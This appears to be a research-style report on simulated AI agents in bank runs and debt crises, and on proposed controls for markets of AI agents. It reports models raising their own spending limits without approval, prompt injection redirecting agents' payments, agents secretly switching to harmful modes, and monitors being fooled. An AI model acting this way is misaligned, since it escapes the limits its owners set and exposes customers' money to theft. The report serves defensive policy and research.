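Debt rollover leaves even less room for caution than the bank run, because two of eight lenders can make the borrower default, while it takes nine of 15 depositors to make the bank fail. The borrower starts with 0.2 units of cash and 9.5 units of assets, which fetch only 0.7 each if sold early. If both lenders in the first wave demand repayment in round 1, they receive 1.02 each, and the borrower has to sell about 2.63 units of assets to pay them. The remaining 6.87 units can't cover the other six debts, which will grow to 6.89 by the end, so the borrower defaults. In the experiment, 26 of the 29 failures happened before the first assets paid out.

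### Three ways to commit

Fu and colleagues then let agents bind themselves not to leave. They compared three commitment mechanisms, all of them voluntary:

In a paid promise, the bank, borrower or project founder offers individual agents extra money to stay for a set time. An agent that accepts cannot back out, and it gets the extra money only if the bank or project succeeds. In 2023, some US banks offered similar bonuses to keep deposits.

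The bank, borrower or founder asks agents to sign an agreement without payment. Those who sign can see how much money it covers and leave after one round's notice. This resembles a standstill agreement, in which a troubled company's lenders agree not to demand repayment temporarily.

Participants organise themselves into **coalitions**. Members can see who else has joined and how much they have committed, and can vote to announce the total commitment to outsiders. In the bank run, a member who wants to leave must wait three rounds and can never rejoin.

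The simulator blocked any withdrawal that would break one of these commitments. The table adds up the results for all seven models and shows how many of 35 episodes succeeded.

| Setting | No commitments | Paid promises | Agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Debt rollover | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Crowdfunding | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

All three mechanisms helped in every setting. The overall effect in the bank run is too large to be due to chance, though most of it came from four of the seven models.

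Paying depositors worked less well than one might expect, apparently because the bank could afford only small payments or a few large ones. A promised payment is a debt, and the bank's surplus is only 1.46. If it promised 0.1 to each of its 15 depositors and they all accepted, it would owe another 1.5 and fail immediately. Averaged over the three settings, paid promises raised the participants' payoffs but left the bank, borrower or founder no better off than with no commitments.

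### Why the best mechanism differs

Fu and colleagues conclude that coalitions work best in bank runs and agreements work best in debt rollover. The success counts alone are weak evidence for this, since the two mechanisms differ by only one episode in the bank run and two in debt rollover. The researchers ranked them mainly by the total payoff to everyone involved, where the gaps are wider. When they repeated the experiment with four of the models and a weaker bank, coalitions saved the bank in 15 of 20 episodes and agreements in 6 of 20. Agreements stayed ahead in debt rollover in the repeat tests. The ranking is probably real, at least for these models.

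The likely reason is how many participants have to cooperate, and when. Any of the 15 depositors can leave in any round, so the bank needs a large group to commit at the start. Members of a coalition can watch it grow, and its long notice period makes their promises more reliable. In debt rollover, only two lenders can act in round 1, so the borrower can approach them directly without waiting for a group to form.

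In crowdfunding, paid promises launched the most projects, but coalitions gave the highest total payoff even though four more projects failed. Coalitions paid off more because their projects launched in round 1.3 on average, two rounds earlier than with paid promises, and money earns no interest while it waits in a project.

### Whether early commitment causes success

Episodes succeeded 82% of the time when agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, and 37% of the time when they committed 10% or less. Fu and colleagues think early commitments give the other agents confidence to stay.

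In the bank run, part of the link is arithmetic. The bank fails only after withdrawals of 8.48 units, so if 6.52 of the 15 units (43% of deposits) cannot leave, withdrawing the rest cannot make it fail. An episode with more than 45% of deposits committed is therefore almost certain to succeed, whatever the other depositors do, as long as the commitments last and the bank has not promised much money for them. Coalitions averaged 6.35 units in the first round, just short of the 6.52 units required.

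There is also some evidence that coalitions gave confidence to depositors who had not joined them. These depositors reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing, while under the basic rules the reported chance rose towards 53%. One agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 put its chance at 5% and gave the committed total as a reason.

But a model that is inclined to stay is probably also inclined to commit. DeepSeek's model saved the bank in all five episodes without any commitments, so its successes with commitments are weak evidence of their effect. The comparison also counts every episode under the basic rules as having no commitments. Without those episodes, the link in the bank run is weaker, though still clear: success rises from 58% in the group with the least early commitment to 91% in the group with the most. A better test would be to lock in a randomly chosen number of depositors and observe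 how the others respond.

### How far to trust the failure rates

With only five episodes per combination, a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. The totals for all seven models are more reliable than the result for any one of them.

Results also varied widely between models. Both of OpenAI's models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Zhipu's GLM lost all five bank runs under the basic rules. Coalitions then saved every episode for Claude and GLM, but only one in ten for OpenAI's two models. DeepSeek's model never lost a bank run but failed every debt-rollover episode under the basic rules, so a regulator could not judge a model safe from its behavior in one kind of crisis.

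The experiments don't show how a mixture of models would behave, because every population consisted of copies of a single model. Depositors as slow to withdraw as DeepSeek might steady a mixed population, or a few models that withdrew quickly might start a run that the slower ones then joined.

Fu and colleagues deliberately chose settings where success was possible but not certain, so the 77% failure rate cannot be used to estimate how often real banks would fail. The fragility does not seem to depend entirely on this choice. In one variant, they gave the bank more cash and better assets, and it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes. It could have survived withdrawals of about 11.5 of the 15 units, assuming the size of its long-term holdings was unchanged.

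The instructions may have encouraged withdrawals. They described each agent as "simulating the behavior of a single depositor", so a model might have acted out a nervous person instead of looking after a customer's money. They also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals in earlier rounds may mean higher risk, but omitted the equally true point that early withdrawals destroy value.

The way agents gave their answers may matter as well. They did not choose to stay or leave. They reported a probability of leaving, and the simulator drew at random in every round. Small probabilities add up over 12 rounds, as a calculation with 15 equal depositors who never change their answer shows:

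| Reported chance of leaving in each round | Average share of depositors gone after 12 rounds | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 46% | 20% |
| 10% | 72% | 90% |

An agent that answers 10% may mean that it expects to stay. The depositors were not told how many rounds there would be, so they could not work out what such an answer would do. Average answers later in the baseline runs were far above 10%, so such low answers cannot explain most of the failures, but they could have started some of them. Having agents simply choose whether to stay would settle the question, and Fu and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

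The commitment mechanisms gave agents fresher information as well as binding promises, and the experiment did not test their effects separately. The bank was also always sound as long as depositors stayed. Depositors who commit to an insolvent bank only lose more money, and forming a coalition does not make them better at telling whether a bank is sound. Before anyone used such a mechanism, researchers would need to test it on insolvent banks too and check that agents refused to commit.

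### Herding and fund withdrawals in other experiments

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models in place of people to repeat classic experiments on herding in investment decisions. The models made more rational decisions than people had, and relied mostly on private information instead of market trends. The economists suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles.

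This doesn't contradict FRAIL, because the two experiments reward different behaviour. If a share's price already reflects what earlier buyers knew, an investor gains nothing by copying them, and only the investor's own information is worth trading on. In a bank run, what other depositors do directly changes how much a depositor will get. A perfectly rational agent may therefore ignore what other investors do in a share market but withdraw its money from a bank when other depositors do.

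Hansen and Lee could also make the agents herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit in cases where following others was the profitable choice. Many owners would probably give their agents an instruction like this. Hansen and Lee also found that the models had picked up some human biases. Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, points out that theory does not predict whether AI will increase or reduce herding, since programs may be less biased than people or may reproduce people's biases.

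*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) provides further evidence that instructions affect how agents behave. It put language models in a well-known type of experimental market in which human traders tend to produce bubbles, and reports that changing the agents' prompts made the bubbles significantly larger or smaller. It proposes prompt changes as a tool for regulators, but this would be difficult in practice because each owner writes its own prompts and can change them at any time.

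The closest comparison with FRAIL is *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a simulation study by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in May 2026. In the simulation, AI agents decided whether to take their money out of a mutual fund, which faces much the same problem as a bank when many investors leave. The study compared language models with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments.

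The results depended on the state of the fund, which Patria.cz's *Víkendář* divides into three ranges. A weak fund fails even if all investors stay, a strong fund survives even if they all leave, and the outcome in the middle range depends on what the investors do. The Q-learning agents all left, even in part of the strong range, where they had no reason to. The language models never left a strong fund. In the middle range, some language models left and others stayed, and it was hard to predict how many. According to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, the language models formed different beliefs about what the other agents would do.

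Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose staying pays 1.10 in 95% of cases and 0.50 in the rest, for an average of 1.07, while leaving pays 1.00. If an agent has learned this average and gives the latest result a weight of 20%, one loss lowers its estimate to 0.8 × 1.07 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.96. It now prefers to leave, so it never finds out that the loss was unusual. This is the same biased learning as in the trading simulations.

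FRAIL's bank falls in the middle range, so its mixed results fit this pattern quite well. DeepSeek's model kept its deposits in the bank, while several others withdrew theirs. The better-funded version of the bank fits less well, because four language models mostly withdrew even though the bank could have survived losing most of its depositors. The repeated rounds, the prompts and the choice of models could all have contributed to this result.

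The risk of runs depends on which kind of AI customers use. If customers use programs that learn by trial and error, regulators might need to protect strong institutions against runs, while with language models the danger would be concentrated at institutions that already had some weakness. Most customers' agents will probably be built on language models.

### How messages between depositors spread a run

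In FRAIL, information about other depositors helped to stop runs. Rajan and Ruaño (2026) found in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* that communication can also start them. They built a simulation in which a language model decides for each depositor whether to withdraw, and can write a post that other depositors read. The connections between depositors come from Twitter activity during the bank runs of March 2023.

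The study covered 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points, and also included full simulations with the language model. Runs were more likely and faster when a bank's depositors were more closely connected, even if its finances stayed the same. Trouble also spread between banks, and the risk rose sharply once the rate at which information spilled over passed about 0.10 in the model. Shared customers made this worse. In a scenario based on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, the simulated banks failed in the same order as the real ones.

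The two studies can both be right because their agents sent different kinds of messages. FRAIL's simulator certified every disclosure, so agents could choose what to reveal but could not lie, and much of what they revealed was that other money would stay. Rajan and Ruaño's depositors could post anything, including their fears. This suggests a bank in trouble gains more from announcing verified commitments than from offering general reassurance.

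Rajan and Ruaño used the model to simulate human depositors and checked it against laboratory experiments with people, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI agents that act for customers. They describe the work as a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast. Customers' agents may not post on social media, but if they read the same posts as people, they could respond to a rumour faster.

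### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is running an experiment called Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The three institutions want to find out how the models interpret information and respond to limits over time, and which conditions make their decisions more alike or less alike.

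If the two kinds of manager behaved alike in a crisis, researchers could apply the evidence from rule-based programs to AI agents with more confidence. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and has published no results. The project covers investment portfolios, so it will not directly answer Barr's question about bank deposits.

### Existing tools against runs

Banks already have several protections that do not need depositors to organise themselves. FRAIL's bank can show how each would work, although the experiment did not include most of them.

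**Deposit insurance** guarantees depositors' money if the bank fails. If FRAIL's depositors were sure of getting back at least 1 per unit, withdrawing early would never pay more than staying. With a guarantee of 0.95, a depositor would need only 30% confidence in the bank's survival to stay, instead of 61%. But US insurance generally covers only up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and businesses often hold much more. Rajan and Ruaño's simulation predicts much higher withdrawal rates among uninsured depositors, and they cite research which found that a few large depositors drove the real runs of 2023.

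Deposit insurance should also protect fairly well against runs by AI agents, since an agent can easily check whether an account is insured. Agents might even strengthen this protection by spreading a customer's savings over several banks to stay under the insurance limit. But an agent might still withdraw insured money to avoid a delay in access, and insurance doesn't stop agents from moving money to a bank that pays more interest.

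**Notice periods** make depositors wait for their money, which can help if the bank uses the time to borrow or to sell its assets at better prices. They also slow down agents that chase interest rates. An agent could get round a notice period by constantly giving notice on every account and cancelling whenever it did not need the money. FRAIL's coalition rules prevented this because a member who left could not come back.

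A **cap on withdrawals** limits how much money can leave a bank at once. Every version of FRAIL's bank run had a cap of 3.75 units per round, and the bank still failed in most of the baseline episodes. With the main settings and no promised payments, the cap prevented the bank from failing before the third round. The extra time did not help the bank, though a real bank might use it better. The price for selling assets early did not improve between rounds, and depositors whose requests were refused could ask again.

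A full **suspension of withdrawals** works like a trading halt for a single bank and has a similar drawback, because depositors who expect a suspension have a reason to withdraw their money before it starts. Rajan and Ruaño describe suspension and full insurance as blunt measures for authorities to use sparingly.

**Central bank lending** lets a bank borrow cash against its assets instead of selling them. To pay out all 15 units at once, FRAIL's bank would need 13.875 units on top of its cash. A central bank could cover this by lending 0.92 for each unit of long-term assets. The assets would later pay more than enough to repay the loan at any normal interest rate, so no run could break the bank. This works the same whether people or AI agents are withdrawing the money.

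The central bank would find it hard to lend quickly, because it first has to value the bank's assets and judge whether the bank is sound. Lending to a bank that has already lost the money puts public funds at risk. If a run lasted only minutes, the bank would need to have its assets checked and pledged beforehand. News of the loan might also alarm agents that watch for signs of trouble.

| Tool | What it changes | Tests with AI agents |
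|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Removes the loss from staying | No direct test found, though Rajan and Ruaño's model separates out uninsured depositors |
| Notice period | Gives the bank time | Only as part of FRAIL's agreements and coalitions |
| Cap on withdrawals | Slows the outflow | In every FRAIL bank run, but always at the same level |
| Central bank lending | Avoids cheap sales of assets | No test found |
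| Paid promises, agreements and coalitions | Keep some deposits in place | FRAIL compared all three |

Existing tools have been used for longer with real depositors, but nearly all of the evidence with AI agents is about the new ones. An obvious next experiment would be to add insurance or central bank lending to FRAIL and change nothing else. If agents still withdrew their deposits when they could not lose money by staying, the problem would be the models or their instructions rather than the structure of banking.

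Coalitions of depositors would also be hard to set up outside a simulation. Fu and colleagues cite clearing houses as a precedent, but those were small associations of banks that knew one another. A bank with a million customers could not organise them in the middle of a run. It might be able to organise its largest depositors, whose agents could sign an agreement within seconds if the depositors had approved the terms in advance. The bank would have to enforce the agreement through the account terms, as it already does with fixed-term deposits. Depositors would also need a reason to accept. In FRAIL's bank, each committed unit ends up worth 0.82 if the others leave anyway, so a careful depositor might wait for someone else to commit first.

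## Proposed rules for markets of AI agents

The bank-run experiments tested ways to protect one bank at a time, while two proposals cover whole markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Researchers at Google DeepMind want to build a separate market with strict controls. Australia's Gradient Institute instead sorts controls by who can use them. Neither proposal has been implemented, so the case for them rests on reasoning and experience with simpler systems.

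### A controlled market with graded interventions

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) address a much wider concern than crashes. They think very general AI abilities could first emerge from a network of narrower agents that buy skills from one another, and that people might not notice straight away. They therefore propose that agents trade inside a market that controls every channel to the outside. Agents would get data through approved gateways instead of the open web, and a person would check payments and other outputs before they took effect.

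The DeepMind researchers acknowledge a "leakage problem". The market is only useful if agents can affect the real world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let harm spread beyond the market. Human checks also don't scale. If agents made 2,000 payments a minute and each check took 30 seconds, the market would need 1,000 people checking at all times.

Automatic monitoring would look for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of a resource. The mildest response would be to raise transaction costs or limit requests for particular agents or one part of the market. A stronger response could be to quarantine agents or switch off risky functions, and the strongest would be to pause all non-essential activity.

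Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a small permanent charge on every interaction, because agents can otherwise flood a market with requests at almost no cost. At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent that asked 20 sellers for a price would pay 2 cents, while one that sent 100,000 requests would pay $100.

These rules form one of four layers of defence. The others are safety standards for each agent, monitoring by independent overseers, and outside regulation. The layers work well together only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer missed 10% of problems independently, all four would miss only one problem in 10,000. But if a shared weakness made all four miss the same 1% of problems, perhaps because the overseers used the same AI model as the traders, at least 100 in 10,000 would get through.

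### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum level of common governance that the agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and agree on rules. None can control the others' agents, and their interests may conflict.
- In open environments, agents meet on public networks with no central authority. Any governance comes from many separate bodies.

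Controls that work in one tier may be unavailable in the next. For example, a company can switch off all its own agents, but it can only ask a competitor to switch off theirs. The framework identifies who could act on each risk, and which risks no existing body can act on.

In these terms, the DeepMind market is a federated system, because agents with different owners trade under common rules. The proposal would move agents from the open tier into the federated one. This would make many more controls possible, but only for agents whose owners joined.

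### One imagined cascade

Suppose 1,000 companies use agents to rent computing capacity. A data centre fails and the price rises by 2%. The agents take each rise as a sign of shortage and reserve extra capacity, which raises the price by a further 0.9% for every 1% of that rise. Each round of reaction takes ten seconds. With this feedback gain of 0.9, the price would end up 20% higher, even though the companies need no more computing than before.

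In the controlled market, monitoring software detects the surge in reservations after three rounds, when the price is up by about 7%, and raises the transaction fee. If the higher fee makes a third of the extra reservations no longer worthwhile, the gain falls to 0.6 and the total rise is about 9%. A rate limit that made each round last 20 seconds would slow the rise, but the price would still go up by 20% unless agents gave up on some reservations while they waited.

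A full pause would hold the price at about 7%, but it would also stop companies that lost their computers in the failed data centre from replacing them. The exemption for essential activity could solve this if the market decided in advance what counted as essential. Otherwise, every agent would have a reason to call its order urgent.

The table compares what would happen in each setting. The entries for the three tiers are inferences from how Reid and colleagues define them.

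| Setting | Who sees the surge | Who may act | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled market | The market's monitoring software, then human analysts | The market, automatically | After analysts have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it |
| One organisation owns all the agents | Its own staff, who can also see the agents' instructions | The organisation | When it chooses, after correcting the instructions |
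| Several organisations under common rules | The operator sees orders, and each company sees why its own agents placed them | The operator can pause trading, but only the companies can change their agents | Under rules agreed in advance |
| Open environment | Each seller sees only its own orders | Each seller, for its own customers | Each seller decides for itself |

In the open environment, ten sellers might each see a tenth of the surge and mistake it for good business. If one seller stopped taking orders, the agents would move to the other nine.

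US stock exchanges reopen 15 minutes after a halt, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Waiting for a diagnosis instead avoids restarting a faulty system, but a diagnosis can take months. A market that companies depend on would probably need a maximum pause, after which it would reopen with restrictions.

The market could keep the higher fee at first and readmit agents in random groups, so their delayed orders don't all arrive together. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe procedures for resuming but don't specify a sequence. They also point out that stopping an agent isn't enough if it has passed work to others, so the market would have to track delegated tasks.

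### Identity and consent

A market operator can limit or exclude an agent only if the operator can identify it. Under the DeepMind proposal, each agent would register an identifier that others cannot forge, such as a cryptographic public key, in a central directory. The directory would link every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner. Without these links, an owner limited to ten orders a minute could create 100 agents and send 1,000.

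US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their customers' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. This duty would not prevent a bank run, because an agent that withdrew its customer's savings before the bank failed would be serving that customer's interests.

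Banks already have trouble identifying agents. In a speech in Milan in November 2026, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for each action, technical limits on what agents can do, and rules that make them respect norms and values, according to Infobae.

Requiring customers to approve each action would also slow a bank run, although Barr seems to want this mainly for security. If customers had to approve every transfer on their phones, a run could move no faster than they replied, so it would resemble the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank more than the run within minutes that Barr fears. But approving everything removes much of the benefit of an agent, and people who receive many requests may stop reading them. The delay would disappear if customers could consent in advance, for example to moving their savings whenever another bank paid more interest.

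### What payment protocols provide

Payment protocols for agents meet some of Barr's demands. With x402, from the crypto company Coinbase, a website quotes a price and a program pays it immediately in digital currency. *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, a German crypto news article from BTC-Echo, cites figures from the data company Chainalysis showing that AI systems started more than 138 million x402 transactions. Most were tiny payments for computing or access to AI models. The signature on a payment proves which wallet it came from, but not who owns the wallet or what the owner agreed to.

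Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records consent more fully. The customer signs a digital mandate that either approves a particular purchase at a particular price or sets conditions for later purchases. That same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched a protocol that gives an agent a payment token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry date.

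These protocols can verify that a payment is genuine, but they were not designed to detect when a million genuine payments are leaving the same bank, so the bank or a regulator would need to add them up.

### Spending limits that an agent cannot change

Researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale tested whether AI models could change their own spending limits on wallets from Circle, a company that issues digital currency. Nine out of ten models could raise their limits without human approval, BTC-Echo reports. Some treated the safeguards as obstacles to overcome.

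Citigroup's traders similarly changed a limit hundreds of times without the approval the firm's policy required. The bank or wallet provider should therefore enforce an agent's limit and accept changes only through a channel the agent cannot use. An agent can raise its limit only if its permissions allow it, so restricting permissions matters more here than improving training.

Even a transfer limit that agents cannot change protects a customer much better than it protects a bank. Suppose a bank has a million customers whose agents may each move up to $5,000 a day. A hijacked agent could steal at most $5,000 a day from its owner. But if all the agents moved the maximum out at once, the bank could lose $5 billion in deposits within minutes without any agent exceeding its limit.

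### Who pays when an agent causes harm

US law has not settled who is liable for an agent's mistakes. At a Senate hearing, Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to say who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Some financial institutions put the responsibility on customers who give agents access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build.

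The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, says agents should not have access to bank accounts yet. It argues that models are not nearly good enough at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. FedScoop quotes its warning that a successful attack could empty an account. The risk is real, though banks also gain if agents can't move customers' savings to competitors that pay more interest.

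Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to deposit a bond before taking on important tasks. The owner would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating earned $1,000 and the overseer caught one case in five, the bond would have to exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

Bonds and liability work less well against cascades, because each agent may have acted reasonably. In the computing example, no single company's reservations caused the 20% rise. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which the law can hold liable as a whole, but a thousand competing companies have no shared owner or budget. Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging agents for adding to systemic risk, which would not require proof of fault. The charge would still depend on an estimate of each agent's contribution,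 and they acknowledge that such costs are hard to estimate in advance.

Insurance could compensate victims when responsibility is unclear, and insurers could refuse to cover agents with poor controls. But an insurer that covered thousands of agents built on one model might face all their claims on the same day.

### Experiments with agent marketplaces

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a simulated marketplace where customers' agents search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and pay. The main experiments used 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, with artificial data. The researchers measured how much customers valued what they bought, minus the price.

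The best models came close to the highest possible total, but only when the search tool found suitable businesses. More search results did not generally help, since most agents contacted only a few businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times more valuable than a better offer.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate customers' agents, with methods ranging from fake credentials to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every method. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

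The only market rules the experiment varied were how the search tool worked and how many results it showed. It did not test transaction fees, rate limits or pauses, so it provides no direct evidence on graded interventions. The results do suggest that agents can create a new pressure on businesses to be fastest. A marketplace could collect offers for a few seconds and present them together, as a batch auction does. Agents might then favour the first offer on the list, but listing the offers in random order would at least stop businesses from competing on speed.

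FRAIL, the set of simulated crises in the previous section, did test market rules, but only commitment mechanisms and a fixed cap on withdrawals.

### What a partly informed controller can do

The operator of a market of AI agents would see only part of its activity. Nagaraj and Lee model this problem for a single deployed agent. The agent's risk level is hidden and normally drifts back towards a safe average, but the agent can secretly switch to a harmful mode, which moves that average. Several monitors take imperfect readings at intervals, and a controller intervenes when the readings make harmful behaviour seem likely enough. The aim is to cap the probability that the risk level leaves a safe range.

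The controller can succeed only if

time to detect + time to react < time until the agent leaves the safe range.

Detection takes longer if the controller is set to give fewer false alarms. The average delay is roughly proportional to log(1/α), where α is the accepted rate of false alarms, so cutting α from 1% to 0.01% doubles the delay. In the computing market, if detection took 40 seconds at the 1% rate, it would take 80 seconds at 0.01%, and the price would rise by about 12% before detection instead of 8%.

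Adding more monitors of the same kind does not help detect harmful behaviour that leaves no trace in anything they measure, or that falls in a blind spot they share. Monitors can also be hacked. By a standard result, a group of monitors can still reach a reliable decision only if fewer than a third are faulty, or fewer than half under stricter conditions. If four out of ten monitors ran on the same model, an attacker who could fool that model could make all four faulty, which is over the one-third limit.

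Nagaraj and Lee's monitors track what an agent tries to do, not the risk that remains after the controls have worked. Market operators could usefully do the same. A successful rate limit makes trading look calm, so an operator who watched only completed trades might lift the limit too early. Counting blocked orders would show whether the agents were still trying to buy.

Irreversible events, such as a payment that nobody can recall, are a separate part of the model. If they occur at a rate of Λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

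1 − e^(−ΛT).

At a rate of 2% a year, the chance over ten years is about 18%, however good the monitoring is. If the owner removed enough of the agent's permissions to halve the rate, the chance would fall to about 10%.

This result follows from the assumption that the controller's actions while the agent is running do not affect Λ, so it applies poorly to a cascade that a pause could interrupt. It also does not apply to a spending limit enforced by the bank, which counts as prevention because it blocks a payment before it is made.

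The model also makes the strong assumptions that risk has only two or three dimensions and follows a simple linear process with normally distributed random errors. The main results assume that one controller receives every monitor's readings. A federated market would not fully meet this assumption if companies withheld some information, and an open environment would be much further from meeting it. Nagaraj and Lee checked their formulas with simulations, not data from real agents.

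Their model of contagion supports dividing agents into separate groups. If every agent reacts equally to all the others, splitting them into two isolated halves reduces the gain from 0.9 to 0.45. Tomašev and colleagues also propose barriers between parts of the market. Separating agents should help against a harmful instruction that spreads from agent to agent. It may not help against a price cascade, because each half would have only half the buyers and sellers to absorb a shock, so each order would move the price about twice as much.

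### Whether agents would stay in a governed market

Agents can leave a market that charges fees and pauses trading. The millions of x402 payments show that they can already trade with few common rules. Strict controls could increase risk if the riskiest agents left first and the operator could no longer monitor them.

Tomašev and colleagues reply that safety certificates could command a higher price, making it profitable to stay. They also want international standards that leave no safe haven for dangerous agents. The higher price depends on buyers valuing safety, but buyers have little reason to pay for protection against a crash that would hurt everyone. International standards would take years to establish.

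A more practical way to enforce the rules is to restrict access to services that agents need. For example, banks could accept large payments only from identified agents, wherever the trade took place. This would not cover agents that paid each other entirely in digital currency, but many of them would eventually need to convert it into ordinary money.

### Power over the market

The market's operator could exclude competitors, raise their fees or halt trading when it would benefit from doing so. The danger would be greatest if the operator also sold agents. Tomašev and colleagues raise this objection themselves and add that a powerful group of agents could take over the controls. They propose several independent overseers and measures to stop any owner or group of agents from gaining too much power, but they leave open how to keep the overseers accountable.

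The proposal would also keep some triggers secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy could also weaken the magnet effect, since agents could not tell exactly when a pause was near. But it makes accountability harder, because a company whose agents the operator had stopped could not check whether the rule was fair. The operator could let outside auditors see the triggers in advance and publish each one after using it.

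### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms if real cascades are rare. A monitor that checked a market every minute, day and night, would make 525,600 checks a year. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 526 false alarms. If one real cascade occurred each year and the monitor always caught it, only about one alarm in 527 would be real.

Graded interventions are a good answer to this objection, because a false alarm that raises fees for a minute does little harm. The market could pause fully only when two separate signals were triggered. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and they were independent, both would be wrong at once about every two years. In practice, real news would often trigger both, so false pauses would be more common.

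### The lack of field tests

No results from a working market show that graded interventions calm AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues accept that many of their measures still need development and suggest starting with prototypes in narrow, well-controlled uses. Waiting for field evidence is also risky because the first real test could be a crisis. Barr said that, to his knowledge, generative AI does not yet trade autonomously on a large scale, so there may still be time for smaller tests.

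Researchers could begin with a simulated marketplace like Microsoft's. They could create the same shortage many times and randomly choose each time whether the market raised fees, limited requests, paused or did nothing. The most useful measurements would be the final price, the number of unfilled urgent orders, and what agents did after trading resumed. The tests should include mixed groups of models and let some agents leave for a second market without rules.

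A company could then try the same interventions among its own agents, where it can see every order and stop everything. The interventions might still fail among competitors, whose agents have more reason to evade the rules. A sensible next step would be a marketplace for something replaceable, such as spare computing time, before anyone applied the rules to bank deposits or shares.
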